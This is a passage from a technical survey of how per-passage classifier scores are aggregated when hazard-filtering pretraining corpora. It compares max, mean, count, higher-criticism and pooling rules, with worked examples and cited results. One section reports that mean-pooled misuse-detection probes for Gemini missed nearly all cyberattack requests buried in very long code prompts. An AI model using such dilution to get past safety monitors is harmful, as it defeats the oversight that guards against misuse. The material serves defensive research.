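Search engine researchers have compared these rules more thoroughly than anyone working on hazard filters. They face the same problem, since a model that reads a few hundred tokens at a time has to judge whether a long document answers a query. An influential early comparison is *Deeper Text Understanding for IR with Contextual Neural Language Modeling* (Dai and Callan, 2019). Dai and Callan split documents into 150-word passages, each starting 75 words after the previous one, and had BERT score every passage against the query. They then scored each document by its first passage's score, its highest passage score, or the sum of all its passage scores. They tested the three rules on about half a million news articles with 249 queries, and on 50 million web pages with 200 queries. The table uses nDCG@20, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the first 20 results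 are ordered.

| Documents and queries | First passage | Highest passage | Sum of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, keywords | 0.444 | 0.469 | 0.467 |
| News, full sentences | 0.491 | 0.529 | 0.524 |
| Web, keywords | 0.286 | 0.293 | 0.289 |
| Web, full sentences | 0.272 | 0.262 | 0.261 |

Scoring a document by its highest passage or by the sum of its passages gave nearly the same results in every row. Using only the first passage was worse for news, but slightly better for web pages when the query was a full sentence. News articles tend to be short, which limited how much the rules could differ.

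Unlike the mean rule, the sum rule doesn't divide by n, so even harmless passages add to a document's score. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) lists it beside the highest-passage rule as a standard choice. Under the sum rule, documents A, B and D score 1.28, 3.40 and 7.00, and the handbook ranks far above the recipe. If every benign passage scored 0.15, a long enough benign document would exceed any threshold. As a hazard filter, the sum rule drops long documents, as the max rule does, and can miss a single hazardous paragraph, as the mean rule does.

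*PARADE* (Li, Yates and colleagues, 2020) went further by comparing rules that combine scores with rules that combine embeddings. It used at most 16 passages of 225 tokens per document and trained each model with its own combining rule. The table gives nDCG@20 for three collections: news articles averaging 700 tokens, US government web pages averaging 3,800, and genomics papers averaging 6,500. The queries were keywords for the first two collections and questions about specific genes for the third.

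| How the model combines passages | News | Government pages | Genomics papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.496 | 0.527 | 0.420 |
| Highest few scores | 0.545 | 0.552 | 0.460 |
| Average of embeddings | 0.512 | 0.574 | 0.438 |
| Largest value at each position in the embeddings | 0.544 | 0.564 | 0.490 |
| Small transformer that reads all the embeddings | 0.566 | 0.609 | 0.465 |

Using the highest few scores did better than using the single highest in all three collections, which is the best evidence here for a top-k rule. The averaged embeddings did well on government pages, where relevant material can be spread through a long document, and poorly on genomics papers, where a single passage often answers the question. Unlike the max rule, the method in the fourth row takes the largest value at each position across the passages' embeddings, so the result can mix features of several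 passages and match none of them.

The genomics results are the least certain, because the collection has only 64 queries and because BM25 scored 0.474, higher than four of the five neural methods. BM25 is a long-established method that counts matching words. But Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on another collection, in which a document counts as relevant if it contains one relevant passage. A hazard filter makes the same judgement when it looks for a single dangerous paragraph. On the 43 queries from 2019, taking the largest values scored 0.679 over the first ten results, against 0.650 for the small transformer. On the 45 queries from 2020, the scores were 0.613 and 0.601. Both gaps favour the simpler method, but they are small for so few queries.

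Findings from search research apply only partly to filtering. A search engine has to put the best documents near the top of a list, and poor ordering further down is acceptable. A hazard filter has to separate rare dangerous documents from millions of benign ones with a single cut-off. A rule that orders 20 results well on average may still score too many benign documents as high as dangerous ones.

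### What happens in very long inputs

The effect of length is clearest in a system that looks for misuse of a chatbot. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers at Google DeepMind, called probes, that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reads the internal activity of the chatbot's model and scores each token, and a rule combines these scores into one for the whole prompt. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. These long prompts were nearly all ordinary computer code, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. Each row shows one probe's errors on long prompts.

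| How the probe combines token scores | Attacks missed | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The mean missed almost every long attack, although the same probe missed only 13.69% of short ones. The moving average, in which each new token counts for half and earlier ones count for progressively less, caught nearly all the attacks but flagged more than one benign prompt in eight. The normal model predicts this pattern for the mean and max rules. The comparison is inexact because each probe's threshold was set on short prompts, not at a common false-positive rate on long ones. The third probe was also more powerful, with learned weights inside each window of ten tokens, so its better results don't come from the rule alone.

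Learning weights for the whole prompt did not prevent dilution either. A probe with such weights, trained on short prompts, missed 87.88% of the long attacks. When Kramár and colleagues also trained it on long prompts, it missed 1.34% and flagged 1.17% of benign prompts, but training cost 22 times as much. Switching to a combining rule that handles long prompts was much cheaper.

### Reducing false alarms without averaging everything

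The main danger of taking a maximum is a single mistaken high score. Gildenblat, Ben-Shaul and colleagues (2020), in *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning*, tried to reduce this danger for microscope slides, where a tumour may occupy a tiny part of the image. They ran the classifier on each tile of a slide several times, with random parts of the network switched off, to measure how stable the tile's score was. The slide then took the score of the tile with the highest product of score and stability. The method separated cancerous from healthy lymph node slides better than the max, the mean and a method with learned weights, on a test set where most cancerous slides had under 1% of their tiles showing cancer. However, Gildenblat and colleagues averaged only the best 10 of 20 training runs for each method, which may favour the methods whose results vary most. For a pretraining corpus,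 the repeated runs would also multiply the computation needed for classification.

Averaging over neighbours, as in the third probe, takes no extra compute and would work on passages as well as tokens. The filter would average each run of, say, three consecutive passages and use the highest average as the document's score. Documents A, B and D would score the same as under the top-3 rule. The two rules differ on a benign text with three isolated passages at 0.55 and the rest at 0.15. The top-3 rule gives it 0.55, because it averages the three highest scores wherever they occur, while the neighbour rule gives it 0.28. A protocol that runs over three consecutive passages scores equally high under both. The drawback is that the neighbour rule also gives lower scores to documents whose hazardous passages are scattered, and it dilutes the score of a recipe confined to one passage threefold, as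 top-3 does. Nobody appears to have published a test of this rule on pretraining documents.

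## When should a document need several flagged passages before it is dropped?

The max rule fails on long benign texts because one mistaken score is enough to drop them. The count rule guards against this by requiring several flagged passages. Let X be the number of a document's n passages that score above a cut-off c. In its fixed-count form, the rule drops the document when X is at least m, for example two or three passages. In its fixed-fraction form, it drops the document when X/n reaches some share f, for example 5%. (Some methods that learn a rule from labelled documents build in a similar requirement.)

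Only the number of passages scoring above c matters, not how far above it they score. With c at 0.50 and m at 2, document A, the company history with a recipe in one footnote, stays in the corpus because it has only one flagged passage, even though that passage scores 0.90. Under a top-3 average, one extreme score can make up for two low ones.

### How many false flags a benign document collects

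Let a again be the passage false-positive rate, here the chance that a benign passage scores above c. If the passages are independent, the number of false flags in a benign document follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least m flags is

1 − Σ C(n, j) aʲ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to m − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j passages out of n. A benign document with 100 passages and a at 1% collects one false flag on average. The table shows how often it collects more, first for independent passages and then for passages that share half the variance of their scores, the correlation of 0.5 used earlier.

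| False flags in 100 benign passages | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | 23% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 14% |
| At least 3 | 8% | 10% |
| At least 5 | 0.3% | 6% |

Each additional required flag removes most of the remaining false alarms if passages are independent, but far fewer if they are correlated. With correlated passages, the average is still one flag per document, but most documents have none and a few have many. As with the max rule, those few are mostly benign texts on subjects close to the hazard. A second flag is good evidence that the first was not a random error, but weak evidence that the classifier is not regularly misjudging the subject.

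### What the second flag costs

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of dangerous passages and 1% of benign ones, and the filter drops a document only if at least two passages are flagged. If a document has one dangerous passage and one benign one, both must be flagged, which happens about 1% of the time (0.9 × 0.01). If it has one dangerous passage and 99 benign ones, the filter drops it about 59% of the time, nearly always because the classifier flagged the dangerous passage and wrongly flagged at least one benign one. The chance of at least one wrong flag among the 99 benign passages is 63%.

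A more accurate classifier would therefore catch fewer of these documents. If the passage false-positive rate fell from 1% to 0.1% and nothing else changed, recall on the 100-passage document would fall from 59% to about 9%.

A fair comparison between a rule that requires several flags and the max rule keeps the document false-positive rate the same. In the normal model, where benign passages score around 0 and dangerous ones around 4, the max rule needs a cut-off of 3.72 to drop 1% of benign 100-passage documents. Requiring two flags allows a cut-off of 2.97, and requiring three allows 2.62. The last row of the table uses a cut-off of 0, the benign average, so it requires many more flags.

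| Flags required in 100 passages | One dangerous passage | Three dangerous passages | All 100 passages raised by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (max rule) | 61% | 94% | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 95% | 15% |
| 3 | 7% | 84% | 24% |
| 62 | 1% | 2% | 95% |

Requiring two flags cuts recall on documents with a single dangerous paragraph from 61% to 12%. When three passages are dangerous, it raises recall by only about one percentage point, even though those documents easily reach two flags. The lower cut-off barely makes up for losing the strongest evidence, a single very high score. A count has a clear advantage when the hazard runs through the whole text, but the mean rule catches over 99% of those documents.

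### Fixed counts and fixed fractions

If a filter drops any document with at least m flagged passages, longer benign documents are more likely to be dropped by mistake. For a benign document with n passages, each flagged with probability a, the chance of this is close to (n × a)ᵐ/m! while n × a is small. With m at 2, doubling the document's length therefore makes a false alarm about four times as likely. With m at 2 and a at 0.1%, the filter drops 0.5% of benign documents with 100 passages and 26% of those with 1,000. The max rule, which needs only one flag, would drop 9.5% and 63%. Requiring two flags reduces false alarms at both lengths, but a long book is still much more likely to be dropped by mistake than an article.

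Requiring a fixed fraction of passages to be flagged removes that penalty. With a at 1% and f at 5%, a benign document of 1,000 passages collects about 10 false flags and practically never the 50 needed to drop it. But one dangerous paragraph is then not enough to drop a document of more than 20 passages. In documents of 20 or fewer, one flag is enough, as under the max rule. The filter therefore drops 18% of benign documents with 20 passages but only 2% of those with 21.

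A developer could instead choose, for each document length, the smallest m that keeps the document false-positive rate below 1%. If a is 1%, that is 2 flags for 10 passages, 5 for 100 and 19 for 1,000. This keeps long benign texts without requiring a constant share of flagged passages, but a single dangerous paragraph in a long text still falls well short of m.

### Word lists as a test of both forms

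The published filters that come closest to these rules count words or sentences instead of passages. The strictest is the one for C4, a web corpus that Google used to train its T5 models. It excludes any page with at least one word from a public list of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that this step reduced the corpus from 395 million to 365 million documents and from 198 billion to 156 billion tokens, removing 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. A one-flag rule would produce such a gap because longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word, though some of the gap may come from the subjects of the removed pages.

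Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list removed 42% of documents that a dialect model classed as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using any word list to filter web text.

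Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, kept the list but changed the rule. For ELMOD, a small German and English language model, they dropped a page only when more than 0.5% of its words were on the German or English version of the list, so that isolated terms would not remove a document. In one monthly web crawl, this step removed 0.9% of the pages that reached it. The figure is not directly comparable with C4's 7.6%, because the pages were German and the team had already removed known adult sites.

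The ratio protects isolated terms only in pages of at least 200 words. One listed word in a 100-word page is 1% of the text, so the filter drops the page, as C4 would have done, while a 50,000-word book can contain 250 listed words and remain. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes a filter with a similar effect. It removes documents that have fewer than five sentences or in which at least 20% of the sentences are questionable. One questionable sentence is therefore enough to remove a five-sentence document, while a 1,000-sentence document can have 199 and remain. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) also relies on a ratio of flagged words, for web text in many languages.

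Developers can also apply a fractional threshold to whole websites. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes blocking a site when the share of its pages with banned expressions exceeds 0.005. The team set this threshold by hand to favour recall over precision, and acknowledged that it blocked many harmless sites. At that threshold, one page with a banned expression blocks any site with fewer than 200 pages.

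A threshold on the fraction of flagged passages suits profanity, because the aim is to avoid pages dominated by it and one swear word in a long article does little harm. But a recipe for a dangerous agent is harmful even if it fills only one paragraph of a long document, so a ratio copied from a profanity filter would miss the documents the max rule is meant to catch.

### Several cut-offs at once

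No single pair of cut-off and count sorts documents A, B and D correctly. Unless the cut-off is low enough to flag every passage of every document, catching A requires the count, m, to be 1. Catching D, whose passages all score 0.35, then requires a cut-off below 0.35. Those settings would also drop document B, the veterinary handbook, because it has one passage at 0.55.

A filter can solve the problem by dropping a document if at least one passage scores above 0.80 or at least half of its passages score above 0.30. Document A meets the first condition, D meets the second, and B meets neither. This rule also has wider margins than the top-3 rule. If B's highest passage scored 0.65 instead of 0.55, it would still classify all three documents correctly, while no top-k rule would.

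Each additional condition can drop more benign documents, so the conditions have to share the allowed false positives. In the normal model with 100 passages, suppose the filter combines the max rule and the mean rule and allows each a 0.5% false positive rate. It catches about 55% of documents with one dangerous passage, 91% of those with three, and 99% of those whose passage scores all rise by 0.5. The max rule alone catches 61%, 94% and 6%, so adding the mean rule lowers detection by a few points for the first two groups and raises it by about 93 points for the third. If passages are correlated, much of that gain disappears, as it does for the mean rule alone.

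Higher criticism extends this idea to every possible cut-off. The statistician John Tukey introduced it in 1976 with a story about a psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned this comparison into a general method. Applied to a document, it works as follows:

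1. Convert each passage's score into a p-value, the share of benign passages that score at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ ≤ p₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₙ₎.
3. For each j up to some fraction of n, compute √n × (j/n − p₍ⱼ₎) / √(p₍ⱼ₎(1 − p₍ⱼ₎)).
4. Take the largest of these values as the document's score.

At a cut-off that flags exactly j passages, j/n is the observed share of flagged passages and p₍ⱼ₎ is the share expected by chance. The formula gives the difference between the two in standard deviations. Five flags among 100 passages at a 1% cut-off give a score of about 4.0, and the score for Tukey's psychologist is −0.4.

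Donoho and Jin compared this method with the alternatives for very large n, when an unknown small share of the scores is shifted upwards. When fewer than about n^(1/4) scores are shifted, the maximum detects signals as faint as any method can. Between n^(1/4) and √n, higher criticism detects fainter signals than the maximum does. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values, cannot detect the signals in either range. Sums do better once the shifted scores outnumber √n, and they work well there even when the signals are weak. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, found the same division for the coefficients of a linear regression.

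The two boundaries are about 3 and 10 dangerous passages in a document of 100 passages, and about 6 and 32 in a document of 1,000. Higher criticism therefore has an advantage only in a narrow range, and only for faint signals, which for 100 passages means less than about 3.0 above the benign average. Dangerous passages are at 4 in the normal model, but would be at 2.9 with the weaker separation implied by Glarou and Jaggi's classifier.

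Small documents create a further difficulty, because the smallest p-value in a benign document is sometimes tiny by chance, and the formula then produces a huge score. With 100 passages, this pushes the score above about 10 in 1% of benign documents, so a filter that allows 1% false positives needs a threshold of at least about 10. Five flags at the 1% cut-off score only 4.0, so they would not be enough to drop the document, although a benign document collects that many only 0.3% of the time. At such strict settings the method behaves much like the max rule. Donoho and Jin suggest ignoring p-values below 1/n, which helps when the evidence comes from passages with moderately high scores. In a hazard filter, however, this would discard the passage that makes document A dangerous.

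The closest test on real text comes from Kashtan and Kipnis (2023), *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, which addresses a different problem, finding a few human sentences in articles written by a language model. They gave each sentence a p-value based on how predictable its words were and combined the p-values with higher criticism. On Wikipedia-style articles averaging about 180 sentences, higher criticism was more accurate in every setting they tried than using only the smallest p-value, which is the max rule in another form. It was also more accurate than a classifier trained on embeddings of whole articles.

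In a separate trial, a human editor changed between 10% and 29% of the sentences in 18 articles. Using higher criticism with one of their two scoring models, Kashtan and Kipnis detected 12 of the edited articles at the 5% level, but also flagged 3 of the unedited ones. Using the smallest p-value, they detected none, because they had only about a hundred comparison sentences of each length and could not measure p-values small enough to survive the correction for multiple tests. A max rule would have the same problem with too few benign passages for comparison. The result supports higher criticism for scattered hazards, but it is weak evidence about document A, because the edits affected a far larger share of the text than one dangerous paragraph in a book would.

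Kashtan and Kipnis note that dependence between neighbouring sentences hardly changes the threshold, but other kinds of dependence can reduce the method's power. They recommend using complete documents known to be negative to set the threshold, as suggested earlier for the max rule.

### Flagged passages that sit together

The count rule treats two flags on adjacent pages the same as two flags 300 pages apart, although adjacent flags are much less likely to be accidental. A scan statistic accounts for spacing by sliding a window along the document and recording the largest number of flags in any window, as defined in *Approximation for the distribution of extremes of one dependent stationary sequences* (2012). Among benign documents of 100 independent passages, each with a 1% chance of being flagged, 26% have at least two flags, about 2% have two within three consecutive passages, and about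 1% have two side by side.

A standard approximation gives the last figure quickly. There are 99 pairs of neighbours, and each has a 0.01% chance of containing two flags, so the expected number of such pairs is λ = 0.0099 and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), or 1.0%. For longer windows this approximation overstates the rate, because one pair of flags can fall in several overlapping windows. *Poisson approximation for two scan statistics with rates of convergence* (2014) gives a more careful value of λ. These calculations assume that passages are independent. *Scan statistic tail probability assessment based on process covariance and window size* (2013) offers formulas that account for dependence between observations.

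In the normal model, a filter that requires two adjacent flags can use a cut-off of 2.33 and drop only 1% of benign documents with 100 passages. If the dangerous text fills two consecutive passages, this filter catches it 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the max rule. With the weaker classifier, the figures are about 52% and 38%. If the dangerous text fills only one passage, the two-flag filter's recall falls to 3%.

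Requiring several flagged passages therefore works well for a protocol several pages long and badly for a footnote. The result also depends on how the filter splits the text. When neighbouring passages overlap, a single hazardous paragraph can appear in two of them and trigger both flags, but so can a misleading phrase in a benign text.

### A second flag or a second reader

A filter can have a stronger model reread the flagged passage instead of requiring another passage to be flagged. This checks whether the original flag was correct, which is closer to what the developer wants to know about document A.

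Suppose that in the normal model the classifier flags passages scoring above 2.33, which include about 95% of dangerous passages and 1% of benign ones. If a reviewer then confirms 95% of the flagged dangerous passages and 1% of the flagged benign ones, the filter drops about 90% of documents with a single dangerous passage and 1% of benign documents with 100 passages. The max rule without review catches 61% of those dangerous documents at the same false-positive rate. If the reviewer instead confirms 10% of the flagged benign passages, the filter drops about 9.5% of those benign documents. The reviewer must therefore be accurate on the passages that misled the classifier, which are harder than average.

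Filters seem to flag many passages that a human reviewer would keep. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators to judge 500 web sentences, chosen to include many on which automatic systems disagreed. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a pretraining filter had flagged. The four filters in the study, including C4's word list, target abusive or sexual language, so the figure doesn't apply directly to biology. The sample was also deliberately difficult, and the annotators agreed with each other only moderately. The filters' mistakes often came from matching words without their context. Requiring two matches would not correct this, because an article on sexual health is likely to contain several such words.

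Review takes extra computation only for flagged passages. If the reviewer uses 30 times as much computation per passage as the classifier, and the classifier flags 1% of passages, review adds about 30% to the computation used for classification. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their ModernBERT classifier, which reviews documents that contain at least two terms from a keyword list, used 0.83% of the computation needed for training.

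Their experiment is also the best available evidence that rereading flagged text can save some of it with little loss of safety. In the second stage of training, the classifier with the stricter threshold cleared nearly half of the documents that the keyword list had flagged. The model trained with this review still scored about the same on hazardous knowledge as the one trained with the list alone. But the classifier reviewed documents rather than single passages, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a reviewer judges one suspicious paragraph.

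The reviewer should not share the classifier's blind spots. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, suggests using a slower, more capable model for offline filtering than for checking a live chatbot, such as one with 27 billion parameters instead of 1 billion. A reviewer can also read the pages around a flagged passage, which may be enough to recognise a veterinary handbook.

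The reviewer rereads only flagged passages and so cannot catch one that the classifier scored too low. The filter should therefore use a low cut-off and let the reviewer clear the extra false flags. At any cut-off above 0.35, document D has no flagged passage to reread. A filter that relies on review also needs a separate check for hazards spread thinly across a document, such as a threshold on the document's mean score, so that documents like D reach the reviewer.

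## How can a rule be learned when only whole documents are labelled?

Developers normally train a passage classifier on labelled passages, but experts usually label whole documents. A biosecurity specialist can say that a paper is dangerous without marking the paragraphs that make it so. Multiple-instance learning can train a classifier on document labels. In its terms, each document is a labelled "bag", and its passages are unlabelled "instances".

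Thomas Dietterich and colleagues gave the problem its modern form in 1997, while trying to predict which molecules would work as drugs. A molecule can take many shapes and binds to its target if any one of them fits, but a laboratory test shows only whether the molecule binds. The standard assumption of multiple-instance learning is likewise that a bag of instances is positive if and only if at least one instance is positive. Here the document is the bag and its passages are the instances, so if yᵢ is 1 for a hazardous passage and 0 for a harmless one, the document's label is the largest yᵢ.

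Document A, the company history with a recipe in one footnote, fits this assumption, but Document D does not, because none of its passages is hazardous alone. Nils Weidmann, Eibe Frank and Bernhard Pfahringer proposed broader assumptions in 2003. In their threshold-based version, a positive bag must contain a minimum number of instances of each required kind. With one kind of passage, this is the count rule. With two kinds, it can describe a document that is dangerous only because one passage names a material and another explains how to process it. Their count-based version also sets a maximum for each kind, which has little use here because more dangerous text doesn't make a document safer.

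### Giving every passage its document's label

The simplest way to use document labels is to copy each one to every passage in the document. For document A, this mislabels 19 of the 20 passages. The errors are all benign passages labelled hazardous, because every passage in a benign document is benign.

The damage can be smaller than that error rate suggests. With the usual training loss, a classifier tends to give each kind of passage a score equal to the share of its appearances that are labelled hazardous. Suppose half the training documents resemble A and the other half are similar company histories without a recipe. Ordinary passages then appear 19 times in hazardous documents for every 20 times in benign ones, so their scores tend towards 19/39, or about 0.49. Recipes appear only in hazardous documents, so their scores tend towards 1. Recipes therefore rank above ordinary passages,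 and any threshold between 0.49 and 1 separates the two.

Copied labels do more harm when some harmless passages appear mainly in hazardous documents. If a routine paragraph on laboratory methods is ten times as common in hazardous papers as in benign ones, its score tends towards 10/11, or about 0.91. Under the max rule, the filter would drop many benign papers that contain it. Recipes also make up only one in 40 of the training passages in this example, so a small classifier may never learn to recognise them well.

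Rathi and Radford tested copied labels on medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their classifier scores single tokens, and its standard training labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe in words. For comparison, they had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or whole documents, and gave each token the label of its sentence or document. The classifiers trained on these coarser labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens. When Rathi and Radford used them to filter pretraining data for models of up to 521 million parameters, the filters still worked, but slightly less well than the standard one, and the difference grew with model size.

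Their test was easier than document A. About half the tokens in the documents their document classifier flagged were medical, which suggests a copied label was wrong about half the time rather than 95% of the time.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a strong classifier can improve on labels from a weak one. They trained a weak classifier, built on a 13-million-parameter model, on up to half of their data and used it to label the other half. They then trained a classifier built on a 224-million-parameter model on those labels. The larger classifier did better than the weak one when trained on token labels, but consistently worse when trained on document labels. This may be partly because the training data contained 8.2 million tokens but only 128,000 documents. Errors in document labels seem harder to overcome than errors in token labels.

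### Pooling functions

In multiple-instance learning, the classifier scores every passage, and a pooling function combines the scores into one document score S. The pooling function is thus an aggregation rule used during training. Training compares S with the document's label instead of copying the label to each passage. The loss is −log S for a hazardous document and −log(1 − S) for a benign one.

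This can correct the score of the methods paragraph. Once the classifier gives the recipe a high score, the hazardous paper has a high S, so training does little to raise the scores of its other passages. Meanwhile, training on benign papers that contain the methods paragraph lowers its score.

*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) gives the formulas and gradients for every function below except noisy-or, whose gradient follows from its formula. The gradient is how much S changes when the score of passage i rises slightly.

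| Pooling function | Document score S | Gradient for passage i |
|---|---|---|
| Max | highest sᵢ | 1 for the highest passage, 0 for the rest |
| Mean | Σsᵢ / n | 1 / n |
| Noisy-or | 1 − Π(1 − sᵢ) | (1 − S) / (1 − sᵢ) |
| Linear softmax | Σsᵢ² / Σsᵢ | (2sᵢ − S) / Σsⱼ |
| Exponential softmax | Σsᵢe^(sᵢ) / Σe^(sᵢ) | (1 − S + sᵢ)e^(sᵢ) / Σe^(sⱼ) |
| Attention | Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ | wᵢ / Σwⱼ |

Noisy-or treats the scores as independent probabilities and calculates the chance that at least one passage is hazardous. The two softmax functions are weighted averages that give higher scores more weight. Linear softmax uses the score itself as the weight, and exponential softmax uses e raised to the power of the score.

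Attention learns the weights wᵢ from the training documents. In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) use a small neural network that gives each instance's embedding hᵢ the weight exp(w·tanh(Vhᵢ)), divided by the sum of these values over the whole bag. V and w are learned, and tanh maps its input into the range from −1 to 1. Their method classifies the weighted average of the embeddings, whereas the attention function in the table averages scores. It matched the best earlier methods on standard benchmarks and outperformed other methods on two sets of microscope images of tissue.

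In principle, a network can learn almost any rule. Ilse and colleagues cite a theorem that any function of a set of passages that ignores their order can be written as g(f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) for suitable f and g. The count rule has this form, with f equal to 1 for a flagged passage and 0 for any other. So does noisy-or, with f equal to log(1 − sᵢ), and so does the sum of exp(4sᵢ − 8), which is best at finding one dangerous passage in the normal model. But to learn which rule is right, the network needs some training documents that are long and contain a single dangerous passage. A function that ignores order also can't treat two adjacent flags as stronger evidence than two flags far apart.

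### Scoring the three documents

The pooling functions can also serve as rules for filtering. Applied to the three example documents, they give these scores:

| Document | Right decision | Noisy-or | Linear softmax | Exponential softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one dangerous paragraph | drop | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| B, benign text on a nearby subject | keep | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| D, hazard spread thinly | drop | nearly 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

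Noisy-or scores the veterinary handbook above the recipe because many small scores combine into a large one. The handbook's nineteen lower-scoring passages, at 0.15 each, would give it 0.95 on their own. A benign document whose passages all score 0.02 reaches 0.5 at 35 passages and overtakes document A at 133, so a harmless book can be dropped just because it is long.

Linear softmax is the only one of the three that sorts all the documents correctly, and it does so at any threshold between 0.21 and 0.35, a much wider range than the top-3 rule allows. But the recipe still affects the score less in a longer document. If the company history had 200 passages instead of 20, its score would fall from 0.64 to 0.18, below the handbook's. Exponential softmax is close to a plain average, because e raised to the power of a score between 0 and 1 varies only from 1 to 2.7.

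### Which passages training adjusts

Training changes each passage's score in proportion to the gradient in the first table, multiplied by 1/S for a hazardous document. The table below gives the result for document A. Training raises the score where the number is positive and lowers it where the number is negative.

| Pooling function | The recipe | Each ordinary passage |
|---|---|---|
| Max | +1.11 | 0 |
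| Mean | +0.78 | +0.78 |
| Noisy-or | +0.73 | +0.07 |
| Exponential softmax | +1.68 | +0.35 |
| Linear softmax | +1.42 | −0.73 |

The mean raises every passage's score equally, so it makes much the same mistake as copying the document's label to every passage. Linear softmax has a negative gradient for any passage that scores less than half of S, so it raises the recipe's score and lowers those of the ordinary passages, as the standard assumption requires.

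The numbers are for a classifier that already scores the recipe high. At the start of training, scores are nearly random, and max pooling adjusts only the passage that happens to score highest, which in document A is usually a harmless one. McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018), in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, argue that this makes max pooling unstable and sensitive to its starting point. Linear softmax can make a similar mistake, lowering the recipe's score further if a harmless passage scores 0.90 and the recipe 0.02. But when all scores are equal, its gradient for each of the n passages is 1/n, the same as the mean's, so it starts by adjusting every passage and becomes selective later.

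For benign documents, the multiplier is 1/(1 − S) and training lowers scores. Max pooling lowers only the highest score. Noisy-or lowers every passage's score in proportion to 1/(1 − sᵢ), exactly as if each passage had its own benign label, which makes the fullest use of the information. Linear softmax pushes all scores towards half of S, and Wang and colleagues point out that repeating this brings them all to zero.

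A particular problem with attention is that training can give a benign document the right score while some of its passages keep high scores. The gradient of the document score S with respect to a weight wᵢ is (sᵢ − S)/Σwⱼ, so training can lower S by moving weight from high-scoring passages to low-scoring ones. In the veterinary handbook, for instance, the livestock chapter could keep its high score because its attention weight is small.

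### Learning how sharply to focus

McFee and colleagues show that exponential softmax can't concentrate on one passage in a long document. The largest weight it can give a single passage is e/(e + n − 1), which is 12.5% for 20 passages and 0.27% for 1,000. They therefore multiply each score by a number r inside the exponent, making each weight proportional to e^(r·sᵢ), and learn r together with the classifier. Setting r to 0 gives the mean, setting it to 1 gives ordinary exponential softmax, and increasing it further approaches the max. They call this method auto-pooling and learn a separate r for each kind of sound. A hazard filter could likewise learn one r for biological material and another for chemical.

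The developer can also cap r so that no passage has more than a chosen share of the weight. If that share is one half, r can be at most ln(n − 1), which is 2.9 for 20 passages and 6.9 for 1,000. At r = 2.9, documents A, B and D score 0.38, 0.21 and 0.35, again in the right order. But a value of r that suits 20 passages gives nearly a plain average over 1,000, so a filter that learns r from short documents will give hazardous passages too little weight in long ones. Google DeepMind's attack-detecting probe with learned weights had the same problem and missed most long attacks after training on short prompts.

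### What audio experiments found

The most direct comparisons of these functions come from sound recognition, where a recording is often labelled as containing a car horn, for example, but not with the time it occurs. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 50,030 ten-second YouTube clips labelled with 17 kinds of vehicle and warning sounds. The network scored each sound ten times a second, so each clip was a bag of 100 instances. They tested it on 488 clips in which people had marked when each sound occurred. The table gives F1 scores as percentages, and false alarms and misses as counts of one-second segments.

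| Pooling function | F1, whole clips | F1, one-second segments | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 45.3 | 35.4 | 1,253 | 3,154 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 41.3 | 3,758 | 2,246 |
| Linear softmax | 49.5 | 43.7 | 2,187 | 2,528 |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5 | 42.8 | 3,437 | 2,239 |
| Attention | 49.2 | 40.1 | 3,309 | 2,434 |

On whole clips, every function except the max did about equally well, and with so few test clips the remaining differences could be chance. The functions differed much more on single seconds. The max missed the most, which is consistent with it adjusting only one instance per clip. The mean, exponential softmax and attention raised too many false alarms, as expected from their gradients. Linear softmax had the best balance, and Wang and colleagues recommended it. On a much larger collection of over two million clips and 527 kinds of sound, all five functions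 had a mean average precision between 0.351 and 0.362 on whole clips.

Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested both functions on 206 hours of recorded talks. They trained a system using only labels for which of 39 speech sounds each utterance contained, then had it transcribe new utterances sound by sound. It got 40.7% of the sounds wrong with max pooling and 91.5% wrong with noisy-or, where its output was mostly blank. A system also trained on the order of the sounds got 14.9% wrong.

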